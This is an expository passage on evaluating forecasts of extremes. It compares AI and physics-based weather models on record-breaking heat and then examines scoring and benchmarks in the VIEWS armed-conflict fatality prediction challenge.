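The Brier score penalizes the zero forecast surprisingly little. If records occur with frequency b, always forecasting zero gives an average score of b, only slightly worse than the b(1 − b) from always forecasting b. For records that occur in 3 cases out of 1,000, the two scores are 0.003000 and 0.002991. Only a forecaster who can tell when a record is likely will beat the zero forecast by much.

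Smoothing the historical distribution replaces the zero probability of a new record with a guess. The highest value in the ten-year temperature sample was 29 °C, and a bell curve with the sample's mean and standard deviation gives a 2.9 per cent chance of a higher one. The earlier 1/(n + 1) rule for independent years gives 9 per cent. We can't tell from the sample which estimate is closer, because it has no observations above 29 °C.

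### How a record is defined

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) defined records in a way that later studies adapted. For each land grid cell and calendar month, the record is the highest temperature in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, and any later value above it counts as record-breaking. Cold and wind records work the same way. The researchers never update the record, so one hot spell can break it several days in a row and in many neighbouring cells at once.

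Warming makes such records more frequent. Suppose the hottest value of each July follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard shape for maxima, with scale β, and that warming raises it by b a year. The chance that year t is hotter than every one of years 1 to n is

e^(bt/β) / [e^(bt/β) + Σ e^(bi/β)], with the sum running over i = 1 to n.

Without warming, the chance of a new heat record is 1/(n + 1), or 2.5 per cent after 39 years. If July maxima have a standard deviation of 1 °C and warm by 0.25 °C a decade, the chance is 4.6 per cent in 2020. It rises to 6.3 per cent in 2030 because the old record stays in place while the climate warms. The same method gives a 1.2 per cent chance of a cold record in 2020. The ratio of heat to cold records is therefore about four to one, close to what Zhang and colleagues counted for 2020, when 162,751 values broke heat records and 32,991 broke cold ones.

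### A ceiling in AI forecasts?

Zhang and colleagues tested three AI weather models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, against HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models' training data came from ERA5, mostly from the same years that define the records. All four systems issue a single value for each place and time.

When all land temperatures in 2020 were compared, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller errors than HRES at most lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had the smallest errors at nearly every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The pattern was the same for 2018. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated those that occurred. The underestimate grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken.

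Zhang and colleagues inferred that the AI models have an implicit cap near the most extreme value in their training data. Zhang says in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that the models tend to stay within the range of past extremes, and co-author Sebastian Engelke makes the same point in Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. If they are right, an AI model shares the climatological forecast's weakness on record-breaking heat, however well it does on ordinary days.

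### The forecaster's dilemma

The headline comparison used only the cases in which a record occurred. This is a poor test because a forecaster who is scored only on disasters does best by always predicting disaster, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains.

The earlier event has a base rate of 1 per cent, and a well-informed forecaster gives it a probability of 10 per cent on one day in twenty and about 0.5 per cent on the rest. On the days when the event occurs, this forecaster has a Brier score of 0.90, while someone who forecasts 100 per cent every day gets a perfect 0. Over all days, the well-informed forecaster scores 0.0095 and the other scores 0.99.

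Lerch and colleagues show the same reversal in a simulation like the earlier one by Gneiting and colleagues, but with a total variance of 1, a third of it predictable. The simulation includes the perfect forecaster, the climatological forecaster and an "extremist", who always adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
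|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Climatological | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

*Lower is better. From Lerch and colleagues.*

A forecaster who always predicts extremes scores best when the analyst keeps only the highest outcomes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that selecting cases by outcome also makes calibrated forecasts in general look biased.

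Van Velthoven and colleagues apply this argument to the supposed ceiling. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with mean 39 °C and standard deviation 1 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The single-value forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39 °C. Days that break the record average 40.5 °C, so the forecast is 1.5 degrees too low on average. For days that break it by at least a degree, the forecast is 2.4 degrees too low on average. The error grows with the margin above the record, even though the forecast is the best possible and has no ceiling.

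This doesn't explain why HRES did better on the same events. Two forecasts can have the same information and the same correlation of 0.9 with the outcome, but differ in how much they vary. One might vary as much as the real weather, while the other multiplies every departure from normal by 0.9, the weight that minimises squared error, as in the best combination of climatology and persistence.

| | Full-strength forecast | Damped forecast |
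|---|---|---|
| Squared error, all cases | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Squared error when the outcome is 3 above normal | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Forecasts above 3, per actual case above 3 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

*Calculated for a bell curve, in units of the standard deviation.*

The damped forecast is slightly better overall but much worse on the extremes, the pattern Zhang and colleagues found. Training on squared error makes an AI model damp its forecasts this way. HRES is a single simulation, neither averaged nor damped, so it behaves more like the full-strength forecast.

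Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran further checks. HRES also did better on precision–recall curves, which count false alarms as well as misses. It again had smaller errors than a version of GraphCast on cases in which both had forecast a record, a selection that doesn't depend on the outcome. The dilemma therefore explains the headline result better than it explains the study's results as a whole.

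### Scoring the tail without ignoring false alarms

The threshold-weighted CRPS keeps every case but looks only at the part of the forecast above a threshold t:

twCRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(z ≥ x)]² dz, for z from t upwards,

where F is the forecast distribution and x the outcome. Raising every forecast value and outcome below t to t, then computing the ordinary CRPS, gives the same number.

In an example from Van Velthoven and colleagues, the record is 40 °C and the forecast is a bell curve with mean 41 °C and standard deviation 1 °C. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the forecast scores 1.45 degrees. If it stays at or below 40 °C, the forecast scores 0.60, a penalty for the false alarm. A climatological forecast with nothing above 40 °C scores 3 in the first case and 0 in the second. If the temperature follows the bell curve, the expected scores are 0.49 for the forecast and 1.08 for climatology.

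In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this score restores the correct ranking of the three forecasters. Even the perfect forecaster improves little on climatology in the tail, with a skill of only about 0.05 above the 95th percentile, compared with 0.19 over all outcomes. Weighting adds no data in the tail, and Lerch and colleagues found that statistical tests based on weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the worse forecast than tests based on ordinary scores.

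A good score doesn't show that a forecast's tail probabilities are right. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) cite a proof that no proper score can separate the true distribution from one with the wrong tail behaviour, and they extend it to sets of scores. They propose checking directly whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as the forecasts imply (occurrence), and whether the sizes of those exceedances follow the forecast distribution above the threshold (severity).

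A forecaster can get the frequency of extremes right and their severity wrong, or the reverse. Doubling every probability above the threshold in a correct forecast makes the predicted frequency twice what it should be but leaves the predicted severity correct. In an example by Allen and colleagues, a "misinformed" forecaster expects large values on the wrong occasions. The average frequency is right, but when an extreme occurs, it is far larger than that day's forecast implied.

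### The same forecasts under different scores

In the first reply to Zhang and colleagues, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) examined how much the single-value forecasts reveal about extremes once every model gets the same statistical correction. They took 2020 forecasts from HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. For each model and place, they converted every forecast value into a distribution of outcomes, requiring only that a higher value never lead to a lower distribution. They then computed the threshold-weighted CRPS.

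GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, including at record thresholds. The correction undoes the damping, so the AI forecasts must already have contained the information about extremes. But the researchers fitted the correction to the same year they scored, which guarantees that no model does worse than climatology. The result therefore measures potential skill, and a forecaster working in real time would achieve less.

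In October the two sides partly joined forces on *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which the first author of the disputed study co-wrote. The team compared HRES with three AI models on 708 sets of forecasts from 2022, at lead times of 1 to 10 days. They judged all four against ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of the atmosphere at the start of each forecast.

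| Model | Heat records missed | Record forecasts that proved false | Forecast records per observed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

*All lead times together, from Biegert and colleagues.*

HRES catches more records because it forecasts far more of them, and about two thirds of those forecasts are wrong. When the team scored only the observed records, HRES generally came first, as in the original study. But it did considerably worse than every AI model at the longer lead times when they scored all cases with a threshold-weighted squared error.

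The second score has its own bias, towards cautious models. The penalty is 1 if a forecast is one degree below the record and the temperature ends one degree above it, but 3 for a false alarm of the same size. A city more worried about missing a heatwave than about issuing a needless warning would want the opposite weighting. Biegert and colleagues separated calibration from the ability to distinguish records from other cases, and found that the four models differed mainly in calibration. Their forecasts contained roughly the same information about records, though Pangu-Weather's contained a little less.

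### Ensembles instead of single values

An ensemble forecasts a range of values instead of one, so it can give a record some probability even when its average is well below that record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The tests used land temperatures in 2022, lead times of 12 to 120 hours, and separate records for each hour of the day.

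They also tested a corrected version of ECMWF's ensemble. The correction, called ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), fits a bell curve whose centre and width depend on the ensemble's average and spread in past forecasts. National weather services make similar corrections before issuing their forecasts.

| Forecast | Brier skill for records over the raw ECMWF ensemble | Forecast frequency of records relative to observed | Records above every ensemble member |
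|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble, raw | 0 | 0.68 | 39–45% |
| ECMWF ensemble, EMOS | 0.14 | 1.39 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 0.21 | about 1.05 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.24 | about 1.03 | 9–17% |

*From Wessel and colleagues. The first two columns are for a lead time of 72 hours, the last for the range of lead times.*

The AI ensembles also passed the severity check, with an advantage over ECMWF's ensemble of about 30 per cent at 12 hours and 14 to 18 per cent at 120 hours. The last column of the table illustrates the dilemma because it selects cases by outcome. The EMOS forecast misses the fewest records partly because it predicts too many, and it has lower Brier skill than either AI model.

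During the July 2022 heatwave, ECMWF's ensemble wrongly became more confident as the forecast day approached. London's temperature exceeded the forecasts of all 50 members at both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed.

Wessel and colleagues argue that the earlier study mistook a difference in the type of forecast for a difference in quality. On record events, HRES was above the average of ECMWF's own ensemble in more than 80 per cent of cases, and therefore had a much smaller error. The ensemble is built on the same physics as HRES, so a failure to learn physics does not explain its larger error.

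### Two versions of the truth

All these comparisons depend on knowing the actual temperature, but most of the land surface has no thermometer, so researchers use either ERA5 or the operational analysis. The choice can change which model scores best, and it also determines which cases count as records. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record cases for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

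Van Velthoven and colleagues used this disagreement to re-examine the original comparison. They took the records that ERA5 shows for 2020 and measured the errors of the two-day forecasts against each dataset.

| Records | HRES, against ERA5 | GraphCast, against ERA5 | HRES, against operational analysis | GraphCast, against operational analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
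| Cold (°C) | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

*Typical error on record events, from Van Velthoven and colleagues.*

For record temperatures, each model has the lower error when both are judged against the dataset it starts from. The same is true over all temperatures: HRES has a typical error of 1.60 °C against ERA5 and 0.96 °C against the operational analysis, while GraphCast has 0.98 °C and 1.36 °C. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of judging each model against its own dataset, which here would compare HRES's error of 0.87 °C with GraphCast's 1.42 °C. They also tested all the models against the operational analysis, and HRES again did better, as the table would suggest. For heat, the better model still depends on the dataset when both models forecast a record, so the reversal doesn't come from selecting cases by outcome. HRES's advantage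 on observed wind records holds against both datasets and is the most robust part of the original finding.

The same team then compared four AI ensembles' forecasts for 2022 with ECMWF's, at lead times of 2 to 10 days, using records from 1979 to 2021. With ERA5 as the truth, all four AI systems beat ECMWF's ensemble on heat records, improving threshold-weighted CRPS by 18 to 34 per cent at two days and 2 to 10 per cent at ten. The team also raised the threshold beyond the record in steps, measured in standard deviations of the yearly extremes. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the two-day improvement rose to between 55 and 62 per cent.

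Those last figures rest on only 28 cases that passed the threshold, many perhaps from the same heatwave. ECMWF's ensemble had forecast such cases eight times too often, so much of the gain came from avoiding false alarms. Even with the threshold set at the record, 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's improvement at two days came from cases where no record was broken, and its ordinary CRPS on the record cases was 3 per cent worse than that of ECMWF's ensemble. Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting rare events, but it is weak evidence that a model can forecast unprecedented heat.

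When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched to the operational analysis, the three systems that start from ERA5 generally did worse than ECMWF's ensemble at the record threshold. WeatherNext 2, which its developers had adjusted to the operational analysis, kept its lead. Conversely, Wessel and colleagues found that their two AI ensembles lost most of their advantage on records when scored against ERA5, and fell behind at some hours. To resolve the disagreement between the two reference datasets, they used 5,778 weather stations. Against the station data, WeatherNext 2 had a Brier skill for records of 0.10 over ECMWF's ensemble at 72 hours and 0.19 at 84 hours, and WeatherGen had 0.07 and 0.16. These gains are smaller than the headline figures, but probably a better guide to what a user would notice.

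### Correcting the probabilities

Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026) show in *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records* that EMOS, the usual method of adjusting an ensemble's probabilities using past errors, can make its probabilities of record heat worse. They applied EMOS, refitted on a rolling window of about 60 days, to forecasts of daily maximum temperature from March to December 2022. They also tested their own method, STAC, a neural network that turns Pangu-Weather's single forecast into an ensemble and gives extra weight to the tail in training.

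| Forecast | CRPS (°C) | Forecast frequency of records relative to observed | Brier score for records (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | – | 0 | about 31 |
| ECMWF ensemble, raw | 1.02 | 1.09 | 28.2 |
| ECMWF ensemble, EMOS | 0.82 | 2.81 | 30.0 |
| WeatherNext 2, raw | 0.96 | 0.37 | 25.0 |
| WeatherNext 2, EMOS | 0.69 | 1.97 | 23.8 |
| STAC | 0.75 | 1.07 | 21.2 |

*Days 1 to 7, from Wang and colleagues. The first row is calculated from their count of 42,007 records in 13.7 million cases, without their weighting by area.*

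EMOS improved the overall temperature forecast in both ensembles, but afterwards both predicted records two to three times too often. ECMWF's record forecasts became worse than before, and hardly better than climatology's forecast of zero probability. The likely reason is that EMOS fits a bell curve to everyday temperatures, then takes the probability of a record from the curve's far end. Record probabilities from a smoothed climatology are guesses for the same reason. For temperatures one standard deviation beyond the record, the corrected WeatherNext 2 forecast 6.7 times too many cases and the corrected ECMWF ensemble 12.5 times too many.

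A much simpler correction worked as well as the neural network. Wang and colleagues replaced each forecast probability with the frequency at which records had followed that probability over the preceding 60 or so days. This lowered WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records to 21.0 and brought its frequency ratio to 0.97. The method is itself a kind of climatology, except that it sorts past forecasts by probability rather than past weather by date. Both this method and STAC have a skill of about 0.3 against the zero forecast. The studies that use ECMWF's ensemble as the baseline don't include this comparison.

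At lead times of 8 to 10 days, STAC still forecast about the right number of records but was worse at predicting when they would occur. Given one case with a record and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the record case 89 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for WeatherNext 2 with EMOS. Wang and colleagues have not released STAC's code or trained network, so nobody else can yet repeat the test.

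The two studies got different results even for the raw forecasts. Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 predicted about the right number of records, while Wang and colleagues found that it predicted barely a third of that number. For ECMWF's ensemble, the ratio of predicted to observed records was higher in Wang and colleagues' study, at 1.09 compared with 0.68. Wang and colleagues compared daily maxima with ERA5 on a coarser grid, while Wessel and colleagues compared temperatures at fixed hours with the operational analysis. A uniform temperature difference between the datasets would have shifted both models' ratios in the same direction, so it can't fully explain the disagreement.

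### Are the models pulled back towards climatology?

AI models that forecast a single value are pulled toward the climatological average, some of them more strongly as lead time grows. In the 2020 forecasts that Van Velthoven and colleagues examined, ERA5 contained 7,754 heat records, 1,084 cold records and 2,676 wind records. FuXi forecast 4,616 heat records two days ahead and 1,158 ten days ahead. Its count fell from 694 to 19 for cold records and from 1,096 to 38 for wind records. HRES forecast nearly as many heat records at ten days as at two. Moving toward the average as uncertainty grows minimizes expected squared error, but it makes the forecast useless as a warning of records. The strength of this pull varies between models. Between two and ten days, Pangu-Weather's heat and cold counts fell by less than a fifth and its wind count rose slightly.

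The evidence suggests that the AI ensembles can forecast heat beyond the old record, at least over the first few days. A model that could not go beyond its training data would forecast too few records and underestimate their size. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen did neither when compared with the operational analysis. Their advantage shrinks as lead time grows, which is expected because every forecast loses information about the specific day.

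But the tests are easier than the word "record" suggests. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that a temperature new to one grid cell may be ordinary elsewhere, so the training data of a global model can already include it. WeatherNext 2's training data ran through 2021, so a 2022 temperature that beat the 1979 to 2017 record could still lie within the range of the training data for the same location. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this overlap by extending the record period to 2021, but this leaves few cases far beyond the record. Wessel and colleagues point to a more direct test, which is to remove extreme events from the training data, retrain the model, and check whether it can still forecast them.

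## Armed-conflict deaths and a benchmark made of last year's counts

Conflict forecasters adopted a climatological baseline much later than weather forecasters, because most of their systems issued a single number of deaths or a probability of fighting. In 2023 the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run, invited researchers to forecast whole distributions instead. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) explains why using two forecasts with low averages. One puts 99 per cent on no deaths and 1 per cent on 120 deaths (an average of 1.2). The other puts 40 per cent on no deaths and 60 per cent on one death (an average of 0.6). An aid agency would prepare for these very differently.

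Thirteen teams took part, and PRIO (2024) counted 23 models by the final deadline. The teams forecast how many deaths the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) would record each month in state-based conflict, meaning fighting in which at least one side is a government. They could forecast for every country, for a grid covering Africa and the Middle East, or both. Each grid cell is half a degree wide, about 55 km at the equator.

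Teams forecast each year from 2018 to 2023 using data up to the previous October. They also forecast July 2024 to June 2025, which was still in the future, using data up to April 2024. In both cases the lead time was 3 to 14 months. Teams could submit up to 1,000 draws for each place and month, and the organisers averaged the CRPS over all places and months.

UCDP recorded no deaths in 87 per cent of country-months and 99 per cent of grid-cell-months, while a few months of major war had tens of thousands. An earlier VIEWS competition had reduced this contrast by adding one to each death count and scoring the logarithm. Hegre and colleagues went back to scoring plain counts, partly because adding one is arbitrary when most values are zero, and partly to reward models that forecast more than zero.

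### From climatology to "conflictology"

The organisers supplied some simple benchmarks at the start. One always forecasts zero. Another, a form of persistence, takes the last observed month's count and adds a little random spread. A third draws counts at random from the past 20 years across all countries, so every country gets nearly the same forecast.

The independent scoring committee then recommended further benchmarks, and the organisers added "conflictology", which uses the monthly death counts from the past 12 months in the same country or grid cell as the forecast distribution. If a country had 10, 40 and 200 deaths in three of those months and none in the other nine, its forecast for every month of the coming year is a 75 per cent chance of zero and a one-in-twelve chance of each of the other counts. A version for the grid adds the eight neighbouring cells, which gives 108 values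 instead of 12. The name echoes climatology, and Hegre and colleagues acknowledge borrowing the idea from meteorologists, who have long used empirical distributions as benchmarks.

A climatology based on a single year is so short that it lies somewhere between the usual climatology and persistence, but it still contains only what has already happened. One team, Drauz and Becker, had entered a model built on the same idea before the organisers added the benchmark. In a preprint, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), the organisers remark that this entry is "by definition unable to predict any changes in trends"; conflictology has the same limitation.

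The country-level scores show how much that matters.

| Year | Always zero | Last month continues | Last 12 months | Skill of last 12 months against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 14.5 | 0.40 |
| 2019 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 0.60 |
| 2020 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 | 0.33 |
| 2021 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 76.9 | 0.12 |
| 2022 | 121.0 | 131.0 | 124.0 | −0.03 |
| 2023 | 53.5 | 679.0 | 50.4 | 0.06 |

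*CRPS in deaths per country-month, from Hegre and colleagues. The skill is calculated from their scores.*

The CRPS of a zero forecast equals the number of deaths, so the "always zero" column also gives the average death toll. Last year's counts were a good forecast while that toll was fairly steady, but they lost most of their skill in 2021 and all of it in 2022. (Hegre and colleagues write that deaths fell in 2022, but the zero forecast's score rose by 39 per cent.) They trace nine of the ten worst country-month scores to Ethiopia and Ukraine, and the tenth to Yemen in November 2021. The Ethiopian government's war with forces from the Tigray region had begun in November 2020, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The forecasts for 2022 used counts that ended in October 2021, so they contained almost no information about the coming war in Ukraine.

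In 2023 the error was in the opposite direction. The last month of data available was October 2022, when UCDP recorded a very large number of deaths in Ethiopia. The two sides signed a peace agreement at the start of November. Persistence repeated October's toll for all twelve months of 2023, and its score of 679 was almost thirteen times worse than forecasting zero. Conflictology gave October a weight of only one twelfth and scored slightly better than forecasting zero.

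Six of the teams' country-level entries had a lower, and therefore better, average CRPS for 2018 to 2023 than conflictology's 49.4, according to a table in Randahl and Vegelius (2024), *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-Based Conflicts Using Observed Markov Models*. The best was ShapeFinder, which searches the historical record for sequences of monthly deaths that resemble the latest ones. It scored 44.9, a skill of 0.09 against conflictology.

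Randahl and Vegelius came second with 45.9. Their model puts each country into one of four states (peace, escalation, war or de-escalation) according to whether it had deaths in the current and previous months. It then simulates many possible paths between these states and draws a number of deaths for each month with fighting. Only this model and ConflictForecast, which also uses topics from news reports, beat all the country-level benchmarks on all three of the contest's scores.

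Other departures from last year's counts scored poorly. Drauz and Becker chose the best number of past months separately for each country and lead time, but scored 54.5, worse than using a fixed 12 months for every country. Three other entries scored above one million, which is possible only if they gave weight to implausibly large death tolls.

### Tree-based models on the grid

Always forecasting zero is harder to beat on the grid, where about 99 per cent of outcomes are zero. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that came closest to consistently beating that forecast. The entry uses models made of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by yes-or-no questions about factors such as past violence, population and climate.

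The forecast has two stages. A classifier estimates the chance of any deaths in a cell in a given month. A second model, trained only on months with deaths, estimates how many there would be if fighting occurred. If the classifier gives a 3 per cent chance, the final forecast is 30 draws from the second model and 970 zeros. The team trained separate models for each lead time, and also tried splitting the area into six regions. The regional version was slightly worse than the global one, and a mixture of the two was about equal to it.

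| Year | Deaths recorded | Always zero | Last 12 months | Last 12 months with neighbours | Global tree model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 23,000 | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.147 | 0.130 |
| 2019 | 18,000 | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.107 | 0.101 |
| 2020 | 21,000 | 0.132 | 0.128 | 0.123 | 0.118 |
| 2021 | 148,000 | 0.940 | 0.930 | 0.928 | 0.925 |
| 2022 | 179,000 | 1.138 | 1.142 | 1.131 | 1.127 |
| 2023 | 35,000 | 0.224 | 0.524 | 0.250 | 0.215 |

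*CRPS in deaths per cell-month, from Mittermaier and colleagues. Deaths are calculated from the score of the zero forecast and the 157,320 cell-months in each year.*

The global tree model beat every benchmark in all six years, but its average CRPS lead over each year's best benchmark was only 0.007. Mittermaier and colleagues used a simulation to judge whether this difference matters. They created artificial outcomes with the same share of zeros as the real ones, gave each a nearly perfect forecast, and then moved some of the non-zero forecasts to the wrong cells. Misplacing another 10 per cent of them raised the CRPS by 0.018 when the share of zeros matched 2018, and by 0.027 when it matched 2023. A lead of 0.007 is therefore about what a model would gain by placing another 3 or 4 per cent of its non-zero forecasts in the right cells.

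The team concludes that the improvement is not random. The simulation is weak support for that, because it converts the lead into other units without estimating how much the lead would vary in a different set of years. The model's success in all six years is better evidence, but the teams already knew the outcomes of those years when they made their final design choices, so the forecasts for 2024 and 2025 are a fairer test.

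The tree models are much better at identifying where people will die than when. In one of the team's examples, a cell in Cameroon near the Nigerian border, more than 99 per cent of the forecast values were zero, but a significant number of people died. Detailed monthly data exist for few causes of war, so forecasts of this kind tend to rely mostly on past violence.

VIEWS' own forecasting system has the same tendency. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which presents ShapeFinder, finds that the VIEWS forecast for the Kenya–Somalia border in early 2023 looks like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in 19 cells and ShapeFinder did so in 8, while the actual number of such cells was 7. This is a single example from the paper presenting ShapeFinder, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

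### One cell in Ethiopia

In 2021 and 2022 every method's CRPS on the grid rose to several times its earlier level, and the differences between methods almost vanished. The tree model's skill against the zero forecast fell from between 0.10 and 0.12 in the previous three years to 0.02 in 2021 and 0.01 in 2022. The grid does not include Ukraine, so the war in Ethiopia was the main cause of these changes.

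The published scores show how concentrated the effect was. The mean squared error of the zero forecast is the average of the squared death counts, which Mittermaier and colleagues report as 81,845 for 2021. Deaths that year totalled 148,000, so the average could be that high only if a single cell had at least 105,000 deaths in one month, about 70 per cent of the year's total for the whole of Africa and the Middle East. The squared error of the persistence forecast for 2023 likewise implies a count of about 122,000 for one cell in October 2022. Numbers this large probably come from estimates for a whole campaign that UCDP had to enter under one place and date.

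No forecaster gave such a count any real chance, so this one cell-month adds roughly 0.7 to every method's score for 2021. The tree model improved on the zero forecast by 1.6 per cent of the full score, but the improvement would be about 6 per cent without that cell-month.

The same war explains most of the 12-month benchmark's failure in 2023, when it scored 0.52 against 0.22 for always forecasting zero. The scores fit well if both extreme counts came from one cell and fell between November 2021 and October 2022, the 12 months behind the forecast. Two of that cell's 12 draws would then be around 110,000. If nobody dies there, the CRPS for each month is

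(2/12)² × 110,000 ≈ 3,100.

Over the year, this one cell adds 0.23 to the benchmark's average, which is most of the 0.30 by which the benchmark trailed the zero forecast. In the version with neighbours, the two counts appear in the forecasts for nine cells but make up only 2 of the 108 draws in each. The same calculation for that version gives 0.026, which matches its actual gap from the zero forecast.

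The six-year average mostly reflects the same few events. The years 2021 and 2022 account for 77 per cent of the zero forecast's total error, so they dominate the comparison even though the methods perform almost equally in those years. The tree model's skill against the zero forecast is 0.03 when the years are pooled, but 0.07 when each year counts equally. Scoring the logarithms of the counts would reduce the problem, since a count of 110,000 would then weigh only 17 times as much as a single death, but it would also make a major war look only slightly worse than a serious battle.

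### A log score that depends on the number of draws

The contest's other two scores are an interval score and a version of the logarithmic score. With a limited number of draws, the ordinary logarithmic score would often be infinite, so the organisers sort the counts into 11 bins, from exactly zero to more than 1,000, and add one imaginary draw to each. If n of the N draws are in the bin where the outcome falls, the score is

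−log₂[(n + 1)/(N + 11)].

Lower scores are better. The 11 imaginary draws make little difference to a forecast with 1,000 real draws but a large difference to one with 12. Even if all 12 fall in the correct bin, the score is −log₂(13/23), or 0.82.

| Forecast | Draws | Best attainable score | Actual score, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 12 months | 12 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Last 12 months with neighbours | 108 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
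| Always zero | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Global tree model | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

*Actual scores on the grid from Mittermaier and colleagues. The best attainable scores are calculated from the formula.*

Conflictology's score in these figures is more than nine times worse than that of always forecasting zero, but nearly all of that score is the minimum for a 12-draw forecast. When Hegre and colleagues enlarged every forecast to 1,000 draws before scoring it, conflictology scored between 0.08 and 0.10 in each year, better than the zero forecast. The tree model still led, with scores between 0.07 and 0.09, but by far less than in its developers' table.

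Copying the draws removes the artefact but adds no information, so the small sample still worsens the expected score, as it does for the 30-year weather ensembles. Twelve independent draws from exactly the right distribution would have an expected CRPS one twelfth higher than that of the distribution itself, and months of the same war are not even independent. Part of conflictology's deficit against the tree model may therefore come from its small sample rather than from not using current conditions.

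### Results for the unknown year

In February 2025, when just over half of the forecast months had passed, PRIO reported that conflictology led the rankings for both countries and grid cells. Randahl and Vegelius' model and one by Patrick Brandt followed closely at the country level, and the tree models came next at the grid level. Brandt's model did well even though its average CRPS for 2018 to 2023 was 132, more than twice that of the zero forecast.

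Conflictology, which builds its forecast from the previous year's counts, probably did well because the largest wars of the period were already in its data. The data ended in April 2024, when the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan had all been going on for months or years. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counts deaths from August 2024 to July 2025, apparently including some criminal violence, and finds the most in Ukraine (57,166), Israel and Palestine (17,427), the Democratic Republic of the Congo (14,537) and Sudan (10,506).

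The tree models appear to have finished first on the grid "among all contributions", according to Mittermaier and colleagues' account of VIEWS' full-year evaluation. Conflictology was a benchmark and not a contribution, so it could still have been ahead of the tree models, which ranked directly behind it in February. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) mentions a closing event in 2025 but names no winner at either level, and refers readers to an online leaderboard for the results. The organisers had planned to publish a separate article evaluating the forecasts in the autumn of 2025.

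It is therefore unclear whether any team beat last year's counts over the full year. A win for conflictology would also be little evidence of skill at forecasting new wars, since a year without a major surprise favours any method that doesn't allow for one.

### Can an average score reward a warning?

The organisers wanted forecasts that alert users to "a low but alarming risk" of large-scale violence. The CRPS is proper, so reporting such a risk honestly gives the best expected score, but that score is only slightly better than the score for ignoring the risk. Suppose 100 peaceful countries each have a 1 per cent chance of a war that kills 1,000 people next month, and one of them goes to war. Forecasting zero for every country gives a total CRPS of 1,000. A forecaster who correctly gives every country a 1 per cent chance scores 0.99² × 1,000, or 980, for the country at war and 0.01² × 1,000,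 or 0.1, for each of the others. The total is 990, an improvement of 1 per cent.

A better-informed forecaster might know that the danger is confined to ten of the countries, each with a 10 per cent chance. That forecaster's total would be 900, an improvement of 10 per cent. In this simple case, the skill of an honest warning against the zero forecast equals the forecast probability. A forecaster who announces double the true probability, such as 2 per cent where 1 per cent is right, loses the whole gain and scores no better than one who never warns.

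With score differences this small, a single war can decide the ranking. The tree models give every cell a small chance of violence, which slightly worsens their score in each peaceful one. When Mittermaier and colleagues ranked the global model and five benchmarks separately in each country, the global model came fifth on average CRPS rank, because about half the countries had no deaths and the benchmarks forecast zero there. It came first when they kept only the countries and years with deaths. Selecting cases by outcome raises the forecaster's dilemma, because it removes the false alarms and so can favor a model that exaggerates the risk. But the global model also led when scored over all cells, which shows that it did not simply exaggerate.

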